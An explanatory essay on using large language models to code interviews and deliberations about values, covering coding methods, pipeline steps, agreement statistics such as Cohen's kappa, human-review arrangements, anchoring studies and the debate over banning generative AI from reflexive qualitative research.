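# Language models as coders of interviews and deliberations about values

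## How interviews about values are coded, and what a language model does

Qualitative coding is a way of analysing interviews, open survey answers and records of discussion. A reader attaches short labels, called codes, to the passages that bear on a question, then groups related codes into broader patterns of meaning, called themes, which become the findings. The work is slow, and researchers have begun to give parts of it to large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write a reply to an instruction (a prompt). Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 56 studies of this kind, the earliest of which followed the release of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in November 2022.

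Some of the text that models now code is about AI itself. People say in interviews, or work out in groups, what they value and how they want AI systems to behave. A model sorts and summarizes what they said, and the summary can be used to create a value specification, meaning a document, rubric or training signal that states how an AI system should behave. Turning people's statements into a specification involves many small decisions about how to label them.

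### Coding one passage by hand

Take an invented example. An interviewer asks a hospital nurse what she would want from an AI system on her ward, and she answers:

> "If it did the charting I'd be glad, I lose two hours a shift to charting. But when we got the sepsis alarm I caught myself looking at the screen before I looked at the patient. I don't want to turn into someone who can't tell any more. And if the thing is wrong, it's still my name on the chart."

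A coder might give each of the four sentences its own code: *wants relief from paperwork*, *screen before patient*, *fears losing her own judgment*, *carries the blame for the machine's errors*. These codes stay close to her words, but a coder can also label what a speaker implies. In *Doing Reflexive Thematic Analysis*, Joy, Braun and Clarke (2023) call the first kind of code semantic and the second latent, and give examples of both from Joy's research on child protection in New Zealand. Joy used the semantic code "Māori as hard to reach" where the data described Māori that way, and the latent code "brown-washing" where she judged that a text used Māori words and concepts as a token gesture.

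Suppose that a radiographer in the same project says he reads the scan before he opens the software's result, and a teacher says a program may mark the spelling as long as she reads the essays. The coder could group their codes with the nurse's under the theme *help is welcome if the person looks first*. Joy and colleagues would count that as a theme, which they define as a pattern of shared meaning around one central idea. Another coder might file the same codes under *concerns about AI at work*. Joy and colleagues call this a topic summary, because it names the subject people discussed but not what they had in common to say about it. Many published "themes" are topic summaries.

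So far the coder has made up the codes while reading, which is called inductive coding. In deductive coding, the coder starts from a codebook, a written list of codes with definitions and rules for applying them. An entry might read: "*Autonomy*: the speaker wants a skill or decision to stay in human hands. Do not use for complaints about workload." With that codebook, the coder would label the nurse's third sentence *Autonomy* but might leave her remark about the screen uncoded if no entry fits it. In the review by Yi and colleagues, 64% of the studies were inductive, 9% were purely deductive, and most of the others mixed the two.

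In one common arrangement, people write the codebook and a model applies it. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), two of the researchers drew up codes from 20 survey answers, merged their lists, tested the result on 30 more answers, and then had Claude Opus 4.7 code the rest. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed 1,500 short written answers from people in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. They started with an existing list of human values and added codes for wanting the system to seem human and for wanting a relationship with it, because both came up repeatedly in the answers and the list covered neither.

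### Whether a code can be wrong

Two coders read the nurse's last sentence, and one codes it as *accountability* while the other codes it as *fear of punishment*. Whether either coder is wrong depends on the kind of thematic analysis they are doing. Joy and colleagues group these kinds into three families.

Coding-reliability researchers take disagreement between coders as a sign that one of them erred or that the codebook is too vague. They value objectivity and see a coder's personal outlook as a threat to validity, so they have several people apply the same fixed codebook. Reflexive thematic analysis instead treats the coder's outlook as the instrument of analysis. Someone who has worked on a hospital ward will hear something in "my name on the chart" that a lawyer will not, and both readings can be good ones. On this view, the researcher produces themes rather than finding them in the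 transcripts. Codebook approaches fall between the two, using a codebook to keep the work consistent while accepting that the coder interprets.

What it means to ask how accurate a model is depends on the split between coding-reliability and reflexive research. Coding-reliability researchers can answer with a number, but reflexive researchers have no answer key. They can still find that an analysis is thin or fits the data badly. Joy and colleagues write that reflexive analysis "cannot be performed robotically, or mechanically", which seems to rule out using models. Some researchers have tried it anyway. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 definitions of the reflexive phases and took it through them one prompt at a time. Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026), in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative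 Thematic Analysis*, take a middle course. They accept that no single set of themes is correct, so they use human analyses as points of reference for their model's output.

### From transcript to summary

Published pipelines differ a good deal in detail, but most run through the same steps in roughly the same order.

The first step is to split the text. A set of transcripts may exceed what a model can take in at once, and quality can drop well before that limit. For this reason, the *Vulnerable Populations* researchers coded their 31 participants in four batches, even with a 2026 model. Jeldtoft and Yousef cut Danish family-history interviews into units of two questions with their answers. They argue that smaller units remove context and larger ones raise the risk that the model overlooks part of the text, though they did not test this systematically and their model, Mistral 7B, is small.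 Splitting can also lose the relation between distant passages. If the nurse praises the sepsis alarm at minute five and says at minute forty that she no longer trusts herself without it, two segments yield two unconnected codes. Deciding where to cut also takes judgment. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), the human coder and the models divided the interviews differently, and the researchers kept the human's excerpts because they captured the relevant passages better.

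The next step is to prompt the model for codes, each with the quotation that supports it. In the prompt published in *LATA*, Wang, Erqsous and colleagues (2025) ask GPT-4 for 10 to 20 codes per interview, each with a name of under four words, a definition of under fifteen, and the original excerpts in full. The model can miss whole passages at this step. On 14 interviews, GPT-4 picked 176 excerpts where two human coders had picked 243, although the number of distinct codes was nearly equal (54 and 51). Limiting the number of codes can also leave out important content. Jeldtoft and Yousef allowed both people and the model up to three codes per segment. In one of their examples, a former brewery worker recalls earning ten kroner an hour and then getting a raise of two, and adds that "you should be grateful that you're able to earn money today". The model coded the segment as work history, economic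 change and positive life experience, but gave no code to the only sentence about how people ought to feel. The model may also invent or alter quotations. Sankaranarayanan, Borchers and colleagues, in *Automating Thematic Analysis with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, list hallucination, the production of false content, among the problems reported in earlier studies. A text search can easily check whether quoted words appear in the transcript.

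Because the model usually codes each interview or segment separately, the combined list is full of near-duplicates. The GPT-4 list in *LATA* has both "Data Source" and "Data Sources", and "Improvements" beside "Future Improvements". Somebody, or some program, has to merge them. Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data*, describe the procedure in unusual detail:

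1. The program finds pairs of codes whose wording lies close together in a numerical representation of meaning.
2. A model classifies each pair as equivalent, unrelated, or one a subcategory of the other.
3. The program merges the equivalent codes.
4. It folds rare codes into their parent code, where they have one.
5. It drops the rare codes that are left.

The last two steps matter most for testimony about values. If only one nurse in forty mentions looking at the screen before the patient, her code is rare, so it is either merged into a broader one such as *concerns about skill* or dropped. The rule takes no account of how much the point mattered to her. To guard against bad merges, the prompt printed in *LLM or Human?* (2026) includes a reminder that codes which look similar often differ in nuance, and the procedure in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) keeps a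 record of every merge along with the quotations behind it. A person can use this record to undo a bad merge, provided that someone reads it. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale showed a model survey answers in sequence and had it maintain a codebook on its own, the codes were good at first but grew too broad or redundant, and the model seldom repaired them.

Grouping codes into themes repeats the coding process at a higher level. Jeldtoft and Yousef's program drafts a first set of themes from 12 randomly chosen codes, then assigns the remaining codes one at a time, drafting more themes only when 20 codes have failed to fit. It produced 10 themes, compared with one human analyst's 19, and its largest theme held 148 codes, compared with 54 in the analyst's largest. Jeldtoft and Yousef suspect that the procedure caused this, since themes created early attract later codes. A model can also leave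 out codes unintentionally. When Wang and colleagues told GPT-4 to place each of 54 codes exactly once, it left out 9 and placed three twice.

After coding, researchers count the results, and a count of passages can differ from a count of people. A nurse who returns to her charting five times supplies five excerpts but counts as one person. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also recorded direction, scoring each mention of a value as +1 if the person wanted it, −1 if the person wanted the opposite, and 0 if the answer was mixed or unclear. Human-like behaviour drew 229 mentions, of which 131 were for it, 76 against and 22 mixed. A count of mentions alone would have made it look like one of the more popular requests. Their model applied codes more freely than the human coder did, so its totals were higher throughout, but the two agreed on nine of the ten most frequent values.

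The model then picks a quotation or two for each theme. It can easily pass over an awkward sentence that half contradicts the theme in favor of a tidy one that sums it up. *Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research* (2025) argues more generally that models tend to omit unusual passages or rephrase them in ordinary language, because they learn to produce likely text. The article infers this from how the models work and does not measure how often it happens.

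The last step is the summary. In *LATA*, the prompt for this step supplies the themes, excerpts and participant numbers, and sets a limit of 100 words per theme. The model no longer has the transcripts, so it can't recover anything lost in earlier steps. For the nurse and her colleagues, the summary might read, "Participants valued efficiency but raised concerns about over-reliance." That isn't false, but it leaves out the nurse's actual point, which was the order of looking.

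Some pipelines, such as the clinical one by Yi and colleagues, guard against this by giving every quotation, code and theme a permanent identifier. A reviewer can then trace any theme back to the sentences under it and spot themes with weak support. To find material the coding left out, the reviewer has to list the passages that received no code.

### Measuring whether two coders agree

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of passages on which two coders made the same decision. It flatters everyone when a code is rare. Suppose a person and a model each go through 100 passages and decide whether the code *fears losing own judgment* applies:

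| | Model: applies | Model: does not apply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: applies | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Person: does not apply | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 85 passages out of 100. But 80 of those are passages where neither saw anything, and two coders who scattered the label at random would also agree on most of them. Cohen's kappa takes this into account:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

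Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, calculated from each coder's own totals. The chance that both would say "applies" is 0.15 × 0.10 and the chance that both would say "does not apply" is 0.85 × 0.90, which add up to 0.78. So κ = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

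The result depends on what one means by chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several definitions, and under the simplest, in which each coder tosses a fair coin, p_e is 0.5 and the same table gives 0.70. A reader who meets a bare "kappa" should therefore check which one it is. (Krippendorff's alpha, which also turns up often in this literature, is a related coefficient that copes with missing data.)

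Recall is a narrower measure, the share of passages truly carrying the code that the coder found. If the person's decisions count as the truth, the model found 5 of 15, a recall of one third. Precision is the share of the model's labels that were right, here 5 of 10. Neither number means much alone. A model could, for example, reach perfect recall by attaching every code to every passage. Recall is the relevant measure for anyone worried about what a summary leaves out, and it can be very poor even when agreement is 85%.

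One passage often carries several codes. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* points out that Cohen's kappa assumes mutually exclusive categories. Agreement can instead be measured with a separate yes-or-no table for each code, as above, or with the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of codes that both coders gave a passage divided by the number that at least one of them gave it. If the human coder gives the nurse's answer the four codes from earlier, and the model gives it *wants relief from paperwork*, *carries the blame for the machine's errors* and *patient safety*, they share two codes out of five, so the overlap is 0.4. This measure does not correct for chance and weights all codes equally. It also requires both coders to use the same labels, so after inductive coding someone must first decide which of the model's codes match the human's.

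All these figures depend on which passages are included in the calculation. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.72 on the excerpts GPT-4 selected, and 0.10 after adding the excerpts that only the human coders marked.

### When the summary becomes an instruction

Readers of a research paper can dispute its coding because the paper names the researcher, describes the method and prints quotations alongside its claims. A second team can also study the same question and report different findings. An imprecise label in such a paper therefore does limited harm. But in a value specification, a developer builds to the label or a training process rewards it, and the system then applies it in conversations with people who never saw the interviews. If a value is lost at the merging step, nothing in the specification shows that it is missing.

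Vague labels also do more harm when they are used to instruct a model than when they describe public opinion. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 49% of their respondents asked for truthfulness, far more than asked for anything else, but these respondents meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted the consensus of experts, and some wanted the model to say what is unpopular. A model that complies by following the experts will disappoint part of the last group.

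The nurse's case is similar. A developer who reads that participants had concerns about over-reliance may add a warning under each answer, while one who reads *help is welcome if the person looks first* would withhold the system's answer until the nurse had entered her own assessment.

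## The case for coding with models under human supervision

Supporters of coding with models argue that large projects would otherwise lose what interviews like the nurse's can show. In a project with forty interviews, a person can read them all and a model is a convenience. No ordinary research team will read several thousand interviews in a dozen languages. Without a model, the organisers will replace the interviews with a multiple-choice survey, or invite open comments and leave most of them unread. A survey could have recorded that the nurse worries about over-reliance. It could hardly have recorded that she caught herself looking at the screen before the patient, since whoever wrote the options would have had to think of that first. Supporters therefore compare the model's summary with the survey or the unread comment, because they think large projects were never going to get an expert's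 close reading of every interview.

### How much a person checks

Hardly anyone proposes publishing a model's codes without a human check, but supporters disagree about how much checking is enough. Light review appeals most to researchers who see the analyst's own outlook as a source of error. *Computational KJ-Ho* (2026), for instance, offers a framework that its subtitle calls "analyst-bias-free", and seeks better results from training a model on texts from the relevant field. By contrast, *A Survey on Large Language Model Impact on Software Evolvability and Maintainability* (2026) used a model to propose initial codes and candidate themes, but the researchers inspected all of them and refined or merged them where necessary.

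The amount of checking can also vary within one project. In *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models* (2026), a small user study of a coding tool, participants accepted the model's choice of excerpts but found its labels less dependable. One complained that the tool often captured a speaker's claim but missed an example given later. The difficulty of the text also matters. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025), human coders read too much into simple sentences, where models stayed closer to the reference codes, but people did better with abstract or nuanced ones. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, propose dividing the labour code by code. A model might then handle codes that speakers signal in plain words, while people keep those that require a guess at intent, which are common in testimony about values.

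### Time, cost and consistency

A model can code a transcript far faster than any analyst, but a supervised project also has to count the reviewer's time. The measured savings in that time are modest. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) timed policy experts as they assigned topics to interview transcripts. The experts averaged 96 words a minute unaided and 225 when they could see the model's suggestions. These averages cover three people, because interruptions spoiled the fourth expert's timings, and their gains varied widely. One went from 110 words a minute to 130, and another from 87 to 330.

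At those average speeds, an hour-long interview of 9,000 words takes about 93 minutes to code unaided and 40 with suggestions. For 5,000 such interviews, suggestions would cut the total from roughly 7,800 hours to 3,300. That is still about two years of full-time work for one person, and neither pace would be practical for a collection as large as Anthropic's 81,000 interviews. Suggestions also don't always save time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found that paid online annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without help and between 66 and 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, though an extra question about the suggestions may account for some of the difference.

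Arguing for models on grounds of scale therefore means arguing that researchers should read only part of the material. Reviewing every code closely would give up most of the gain in scale, so a team that wants that gain has to decide what nobody will read. *Research in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which an organisation describes how it rebuilt its analysis pipeline, calls the tension between scale and meaning foundational.

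Supporters also expect models to bring in people whom formal consultation leaves out. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, points out that institutions tend to discount contributions that do not follow their own conventions of argument. In one project he describes, researchers judged that between 92% and 96% of the sentences in sampled European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. Models can simplify such texts, and Sharoff suggests they can also turn a participant's personal story into a structured argument that officials will recognise. The second use is riskier, because restating a story such as the nurse's remark about the sepsis alarm as an argument could easily produce the "concerns about over-reliance" that lost her point. Sharoff also cites a study of 1,850 people in Germany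 who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, so the technology may put off some of the people it is meant to include.

The remaining argument is about consistency. A person who codes two hundred transcripts over six weeks gets tired, and her sense of what a code means may shift. A model receives the same instructions each time. When Liu and colleagues ran four models twice on the same messages from teachers, each model's two runs agreed with a kappa between 0.87 and 0.995. Their three trained human coders, after three rounds of practice together, shared only about half their codes (a Jaccard overlap of 0.52). These figures are not directly comparable, because the first compares each model with itself and the second compares different people. A fair test would have the same person code the messages again a month later. Consistency also has a drawback, because a model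 that misreads a phrase may misread it in every transcript.

Still, disagreement among human coders weakens any claim that a trained team supplies the right answer. Liu and colleagues asked an education researcher to compare sets of codes without knowing their source, and the researcher preferred human and model coding about equally often. In a blind comparison of initial codes in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators picked the model's 58 times out of 95. Supporters argue that if the model's drafts are that good, it makes sense to start from them.

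### People write the codebook and the model applies it

Under this arrangement, people still choose the categories. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests one such procedure, Smart Coder, on 72 interview transcripts from middle-school mathematics teachers in New Jersey and Florida. The task was to score each transcript on four mathematical ideas, including covariance, the way two quantities change together. A score of 0 meant no evidence of the idea, 1 meant partial or implicit evidence, and 2 meant a clear explanation. Two experts scored the transcripts independently and discussed their differences until they agreed, and their agreed scores served as the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then did the same task using Smart Coder, which has three phases.

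1. **Instruction.** Researchers refine the wording of the rubric, the decision rules and the examples, and test each version on a few transcripts that the experts have already scored. If kappa does not exceed 0.61, they study the disagreements, sharpen the line between neighbouring scores, add borderline examples and test again.
2. **Prompt strategy.** The model works through four steps before it gives a score. It finds the relevant text, compares it with the definition, judges how strong or complete the evidence is, and converts that judgment into a number. A reviewer can read these steps, although Tang and colleagues caution that they may not reflect how the model actually arrived at the score.
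3. **Reliability check.** The model scores the same transcript ten times and the majority wins. A split such as six to four marks a decision that a person should look at.

Tang and colleagues set aside 12 transcripts for development and tested the procedure on the other 60. They ran each combination of steps with the refined prompt and again with its first draft.

| What the model was given | Kappa, first-draft prompt | Kappa, refined prompt | Transcripts with all four scores right, refined prompt |
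|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric and examples | 0.43 | 0.49 | 33% |
| Plus the four steps | 0.36 | 0.60 | 47% |
| Plus ten runs | 0.37 | 0.53 | 38% |
| Plus both | 0.38 | 0.61 | 45% |

The refined prompt did better in every row. Adding the four steps improved agreement only after people had refined the prompt, and reduced agreement before then. This is good evidence for supervision at the start of a project, when researchers explain what they mean by a code. The ten runs added less, and repeating a task can only show that the model is consistent, since it may give the same wrong score ten times.

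Results on the 60 new transcripts fell well short of those in development, where the chosen prompt had reached a kappa of 0.74. Even the best configuration only just reached the level that the prompt had to exceed in development. Part of the reason for the drop is that the development test was small. It used five transcripts with four scores each, and the chosen prompt got 18 of the 20 decisions right. A rival prompt got only two fewer right, but its kappa was 0.55 and it failed.

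The overall kappa also masks low values for some themes. For *quantity*, kappa was 0.24 with the refined prompt and 0.39 after the four steps were added. For *covariance*, the model and the experts agreed on 93% of transcripts, but kappa was 0.20, a gap that Tang and colleagues attribute to the uneven distribution of scores.

Two features of the test limit how far its results apply to interviews on values. The first is that the texts were short, averaging about 170 words and punctuation marks, and the model tended to do better on the shorter ones. An hour-long interview is some fifty times longer. The second is that experts can usually settle what counts as a correct explanation of the subject tested. It is easier to decide whether a teacher has explained covariance than whether a nurse is talking about accountability or about fear. The procedure also flags unstable decisions for human review,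 but Tang and colleagues measured only the model's scores. No one reviewed the flagged cases, so the study does not show how much review would have improved the scores.

### The model as second coder

Many teams have two people code the same material so that each can catch what the other missed. A model can be the second coder. The person codes first, without seeing the model's labels, and the model then codes the same passages using the same codebook. Where their codes differ, the team goes back to the transcript and may decide to keep both.

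*Exploring the Human-LLM Synergy in Advancing Theory-driven Qualitative Analysis* (2024) used a model to code messages that three people had already coded for stigma. Before the model coded them, a specialist on the team confirmed the codes for messages on which the three had disagreed. The model's prompt contained the names of the codes, keywords, extra rules and examples, and the researchers tried different prompts to find the one that brought the model closest to the human coders. This makes sense if the model will later take over the coding, but less sense if it is meant to check the human coders, because a model tuned to agree with them will catch fewer of their mistakes.

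The arrangement saves the second coder's time but not the first's, so it does little for a project with thousands of interviews. It also directs attention only to disagreements, so nobody rechecks the cases where the person and the model make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues found some codes on which people and models agreed moderately well, but their expert often endorsed neither's coding.

*Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of participatory urban planning, gave models a larger part. The human authors drafted the codebook from the source material and added relevant themes that a model had suggested. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, applied the codebook, and a third model settled their disagreements. Two authors then reviewed the result independently. If both rejected the models' code and chose the same alternative, that alternative replaced it. A person settled the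 remaining disagreements. People made the final decision on every code, but they started from a finished answer that three models had worked on.

### The model drafts and people audit a sample

Only this arrangement, in which a model codes everything and people check some of the codes, offers savings that grow with the size of the project. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) tested a version of it on interview transcripts. A small model coded each transcript sentence by sentence and gave every code a confidence score between 0 and 1. It then reviewed each sentence and either kept or revised its code, with a new score. Such scores can help an auditor decide where to look, but the auditor in the experiment was GPT-5.2, a stronger model that stood in for a person. The test can therefore show how well the procedure chooses what to check, but not whether a tired human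 auditor would spot the errors.

If people check only the codes in which a model has low confidence, they may miss codes that it got wrong with high confidence. Checking a random sample avoids this problem and gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. If people check 200 randomly chosen codes out of 10,000 and find 10 wrong, the error rate is about 5%, plus or minus roughly three percentage points. Researchers can also use a human-coded sample to correct the model's totals statistically.

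An audit for omissions has to sample passages rather than codes, and a random sample will contain few passages that express a rare view. Suppose 100 passages out of 10,000 express the nurse's worry about where she looks first. A random sample of 200 passages will contain about two of them. The auditor could find the model's work excellent overall and still not know whether it had missed most of the other 98. Researchers who care about rare views need a larger sample or a targeted search for passages like the nurse's.

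### Who decides what a passage means

These arrangements all assume that a person can delegate some of the reading and still be the one who interprets. In an open letter, 419 qualitative researchers denied this and rejected generative AI for reflexive work. Between March and June 2026, three articles in the journal *Qualitative Inquiry* replied to the controversy. The articles agree that researchers should not hand interpretation over to a model, but they differ on what ensures that a person does the interpreting.

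*Beyond Binary Positions* (Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues, 2026) argues that generative AI can give legitimate analytic support "under close researcher leadership and control", and compares it with the software that qualitative researchers have long used to organise codes. The comparison is only partly convincing, because older programs mostly stored and sorted codes that a researcher had made, whereas a language model proposes what a passage means.

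Greenhalgh (2026), in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the critics' concerns about meaning-making, reflexivity, bias and environmental harm, but thinks they do not justify banning every use of AI. For her, the question is who has epistemic authority, that is, whose judgment counts as knowledge of what the data mean. She distinguishes AI-led analysis from human-led practices. Under that distinction, having a reviewer would not be enough, since an analysis still seems AI-led if the model made the themes and a person approved them. Greenhalgh also wants governance to address the ethical and environmental risks, so individual researchers would not be solely responsible for them.

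In *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer give the most detailed account of what the researcher should do. They see the model as a way to challenge the researcher's own reading, by suggesting another interpretation of a passage or looking for cases that contradict a theme. The researcher keeps control of the interpretation, and shows that she has, by documenting her prompts, paying attention to the model's biases and analysing part of the data herself for comparison. They call this technological reflexivity. In the nurse's case, a researcher who had settled on *concerns about over-reliance* might ask for a rival reading and get one about the order of looking. The model would have influenced the result, but the researcher would have had to go back to the interview to decide between the two readings.

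Supporters also differ on what would prove that a supervised model works. Smart Coder uses kappa to decide when the model is ready. Friese and Nguyen-Trung reject that test for reflexive work. In a passage that Glessmer (2026) quotes from another of their articles, they call the use of such scores to prove that AI works "a textbook definition of methodological incongruence". They therefore can't cite Smart Coder's results to defend AI, and have to appeal to the quality of the researcher's engagement with the data. That engagement is hard for outsiders to check, and it is the first thing to suffer if reviewers go along with what the model proposes.

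### Whether reviewers adopt what the model proposes

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Choi and colleagues tested this with four policy experts, using interviews with prominent figures in Indian AI policy about their organisations' values and priorities.

In the first stage, the experts drew up lists of topics. Two worked unaided, listing 14 and 21 topics respectively, and then combined their lists into one of 27. The other two started from 22 topics generated by GPT-4 and ended with 12, most of them from the model's list. They mainly grouped or removed topics and seldom added any. All four then agreed on a final list of 20. Five of these did not appear in the model's list in any form, including civil society advocacy and policing and surveillance. The experts insisted on keeping policing and surveillance, although it took up little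 of the interviews.

In the second stage, each expert applied the final list to one transcript unaided and to another with the model's codes visible. Average agreement with the model, measured by kappa, was 0.44 without the codes and 0.72 with them. Agreement rose for all four experts, but by very different amounts. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the study is small and each person coded different transcripts with and without the model's codes.

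Schroeder and colleagues ran a much larger, preregistered experiment with 410 online annotators. The material came mainly from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Annotators who couldn't see GPT-4's suggested labels chose 40% of them anyway. Those who could see the suggestions chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. They also felt more confident that they understood the task and the community.

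Unaided annotators found 4 excerpts in which residents spoke of basing their vaccine decisions on data, while annotators who saw the model's suggestions found 19. A health department that read the second result would put much more weight on data when explaining why people chose to be vaccinated.

Review can also make a model look better than it is. Schroeder and colleagues scored the same GPT-4 labels twice using F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The labels scored 0.47 against those of unaided annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen the model's suggestions. If a project reports high agreement between its model and its reviewers, a reader should ask whether the reviewers had already seen the model's codes.

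Neither experiment shows that the reviewers were wrong to follow the model. Perhaps the unaided annotators overlooked 15 excerpts about data and the model pointed them out. Measuring how often reviewers miss real errors requires a task with known answers, like the one in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of greenhouse gas emissions. They had written the figures and planted errors among them. Reviewers caught 82% of the errors in which digits were wrong, about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong cell, and 31% of those they could notice only by understanding the reporting rules.

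Emissions tables are very different from interviews, but the pattern is still worrying for anyone who reviews codes. A reviewer can check an altered quotation against the transcript, just as they can check a wrong digit against its source. A code such as *concerns about over-reliance* is harder to fault, because it fits the nurse's words well enough that a reviewer must understand what she meant to see what is missing.

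Beck and colleagues also found that people with a less favourable attitude to AI caught more errors, and that reviewers made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right figure themselves. A bonus for the most accurate reviewers made no clear difference. The first two findings suggest that projects should include sceptics among their reviewers and let reviewers reject a code without immediately having to write a better one.

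The usual reply to the anchoring experiments is that researchers who know their data are harder to sway than online annotators. *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026) offers some support for this. Its three researchers at first found the model's structure helpful, but kept their own codes whenever the two conflicted. One observed that the model's codes took the emotion out of emotionally charged language. However, this evidence covers only the conflicts the researchers noticed, and the study did not test what they would have written without seeing the model's structure. Expertise may also not be enough to prevent anchoring, since the policy experts in Choi's study knew their field too.

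A better reply is to have people code some of the interviews before they see the model's codes, so that those codes cannot anchor them. The experiments relied on such coders for their baseline, and Ibrahim and colleagues similarly want researchers to analyse part of the data on their own. In the project with 5,000 hour-long interviews, two people could code 200 interviews, 100 each, in about 310 hours at the unaided speed that Choi and colleagues measured. By comparing their codes with the model's, they would learn which codes it tends to miss or overuse, and could concentrate on those when they review its work on the other 4,800.

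## The case for keeping models out of interpretation

*We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025) is an open letter in *Qualitative Inquiry* signed by 419 researchers from 32 countries. Two of its five authors, Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, developed reflexive thematic analysis. Having people code 200 of 5,000 interviews before they see the model's codes would guard against anchoring, but it would not satisfy the signatories, because a model would still have coded the other 4,800.

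The signatories give three reasons: generative AI cannot make meaning, qualitative research should remain a human practice, and the technology harms workers and the environment.

### Whether a model makes meaning

Jowsey and colleagues call generative AI "simulated intelligence". They argue that a model predicts which words are likely to come next and understands neither the words nor the world they refer to. On this view, a model can give the nurse's remark about the sepsis alarm a fitting label without understanding what troubled her, because its training text contains many similar remarks and labels.

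Their claim could be a prediction that a model's codes will be poor because the model will miss whatever takes understanding to notice. It could also be a claim about what a code is, so that even a perfect label from a model would not be an interpretation. Only the second claim supports a ban with no exceptions, because a ban based on poor quality would no longer be justified once models improved enough.

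### Why reflexive analysis needs a person

The signatories hold that reflexive analysis requires a "subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher". Such a researcher examines how her own profession, language or faith shapes what she hears. For example, an analyst who once worked on a ward can ask whether she hears blame in "my name on the chart" because a hospital once blamed her. A model also has biases, which come from its training. If asked, it will describe its possible biases, but the signatories would regard that description as more predicted text.

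One way to reconstruct the argument beneath these two reasons is as follows.

1. In reflexive analysis, a theme is an interpretation that a researcher makes from a position she can examine. The transcript does not contain it.
2. A language model does not understand the text and has no position that it can examine.
3. So a model's output is not a theme, even when its words match a researcher's.
4. Coding already involves interpretation, so a model's output is not a code either.
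5. Reflexive researchers should therefore not use a model in any phase of analysis.

Step 3 sounds less odd when compared with promises. A woman who says "I promise to return the book" takes on an obligation that a parrot making the same sounds does not. When a researcher writes *help is welcome if the person looks first*, she commits herself to a view of what the nurse, the radiographer and the teacher have in common, and a colleague can ask her to defend it. If a model prints the same words, nobody has yet committed to anything. We could learn something about the model by counting how often its wording matches the researcher's, but not whether it makes themes.

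The argument's weak point is the move to step 5. Even if a model cannot supply codes or themes, a researcher might still test her own interpretation against its output, as she might with a chance remark from a colleague. *From bullshit to friction* makes roughly this argument. It accepts that models are incapable of genuine reflexive analysis but still proposes a "dialogic" view of their use.

To reach step 5, the signatories also need the premise that a model's output interferes with the researcher's own reading. *Engaged and Responsible Scholarship* (2025) offers a version of this premise, arguing that placing a model between researchers and the people they study distorts the conditions for sound knowledge. The anchoring experiments give this some support, but their annotators saw the model's labels before forming their own judgments. The premise is much less convincing for a researcher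 who codes an interview herself before asking a model for a rival reading.

### Harm to workers and the environment

The remaining reason is that building and running the models harms the environment and the workers who have to filter out toxic content, as Glessmer (2026) summarises it in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*. Goh (2026) criticises the letter in *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, but grants much of this. Goh writes that data centres use enormous amounts of energy, and that the people in Kenya, the Philippines and elsewhere who train and moderate these systems often work in brutal conditions for very low pay.

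The signatories acknowledge that this objection is more ethical than methodological, but they ask readers to consider it alongside the other two. This is presumably because, if a model cannot do interpretive work at all, researchers who use it for such work cause harm without any benefit.

The objection to models' energy use and moderators' pay can be made without the argument about meaning, and it then applies to more research than the letter covers. A model uses the same energy whether a researcher calls her study reflexive or asks the model to count mentions of truthfulness. A company that paid its moderators well and ran on clean power would meet the objection without showing that its model understands anything. How much weight the objection deserves in a given project depends on how much harm the project adds and whether a smaller model would do.

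Projects about AI have a particular reason to take objections to using models seriously. Some participants will say in their interviews that they dislike how AI companies treat workers or use energy. They may not want a model to read their transcripts, and the research team can ask them before the analysis starts.

### What the letter covers

In their letter, Jowsey and colleagues reject generative AI at every stage of reflexive analysis, including initial coding. This excludes using a model to draft codes for people to correct, or to code second as a check, even with good supervision.

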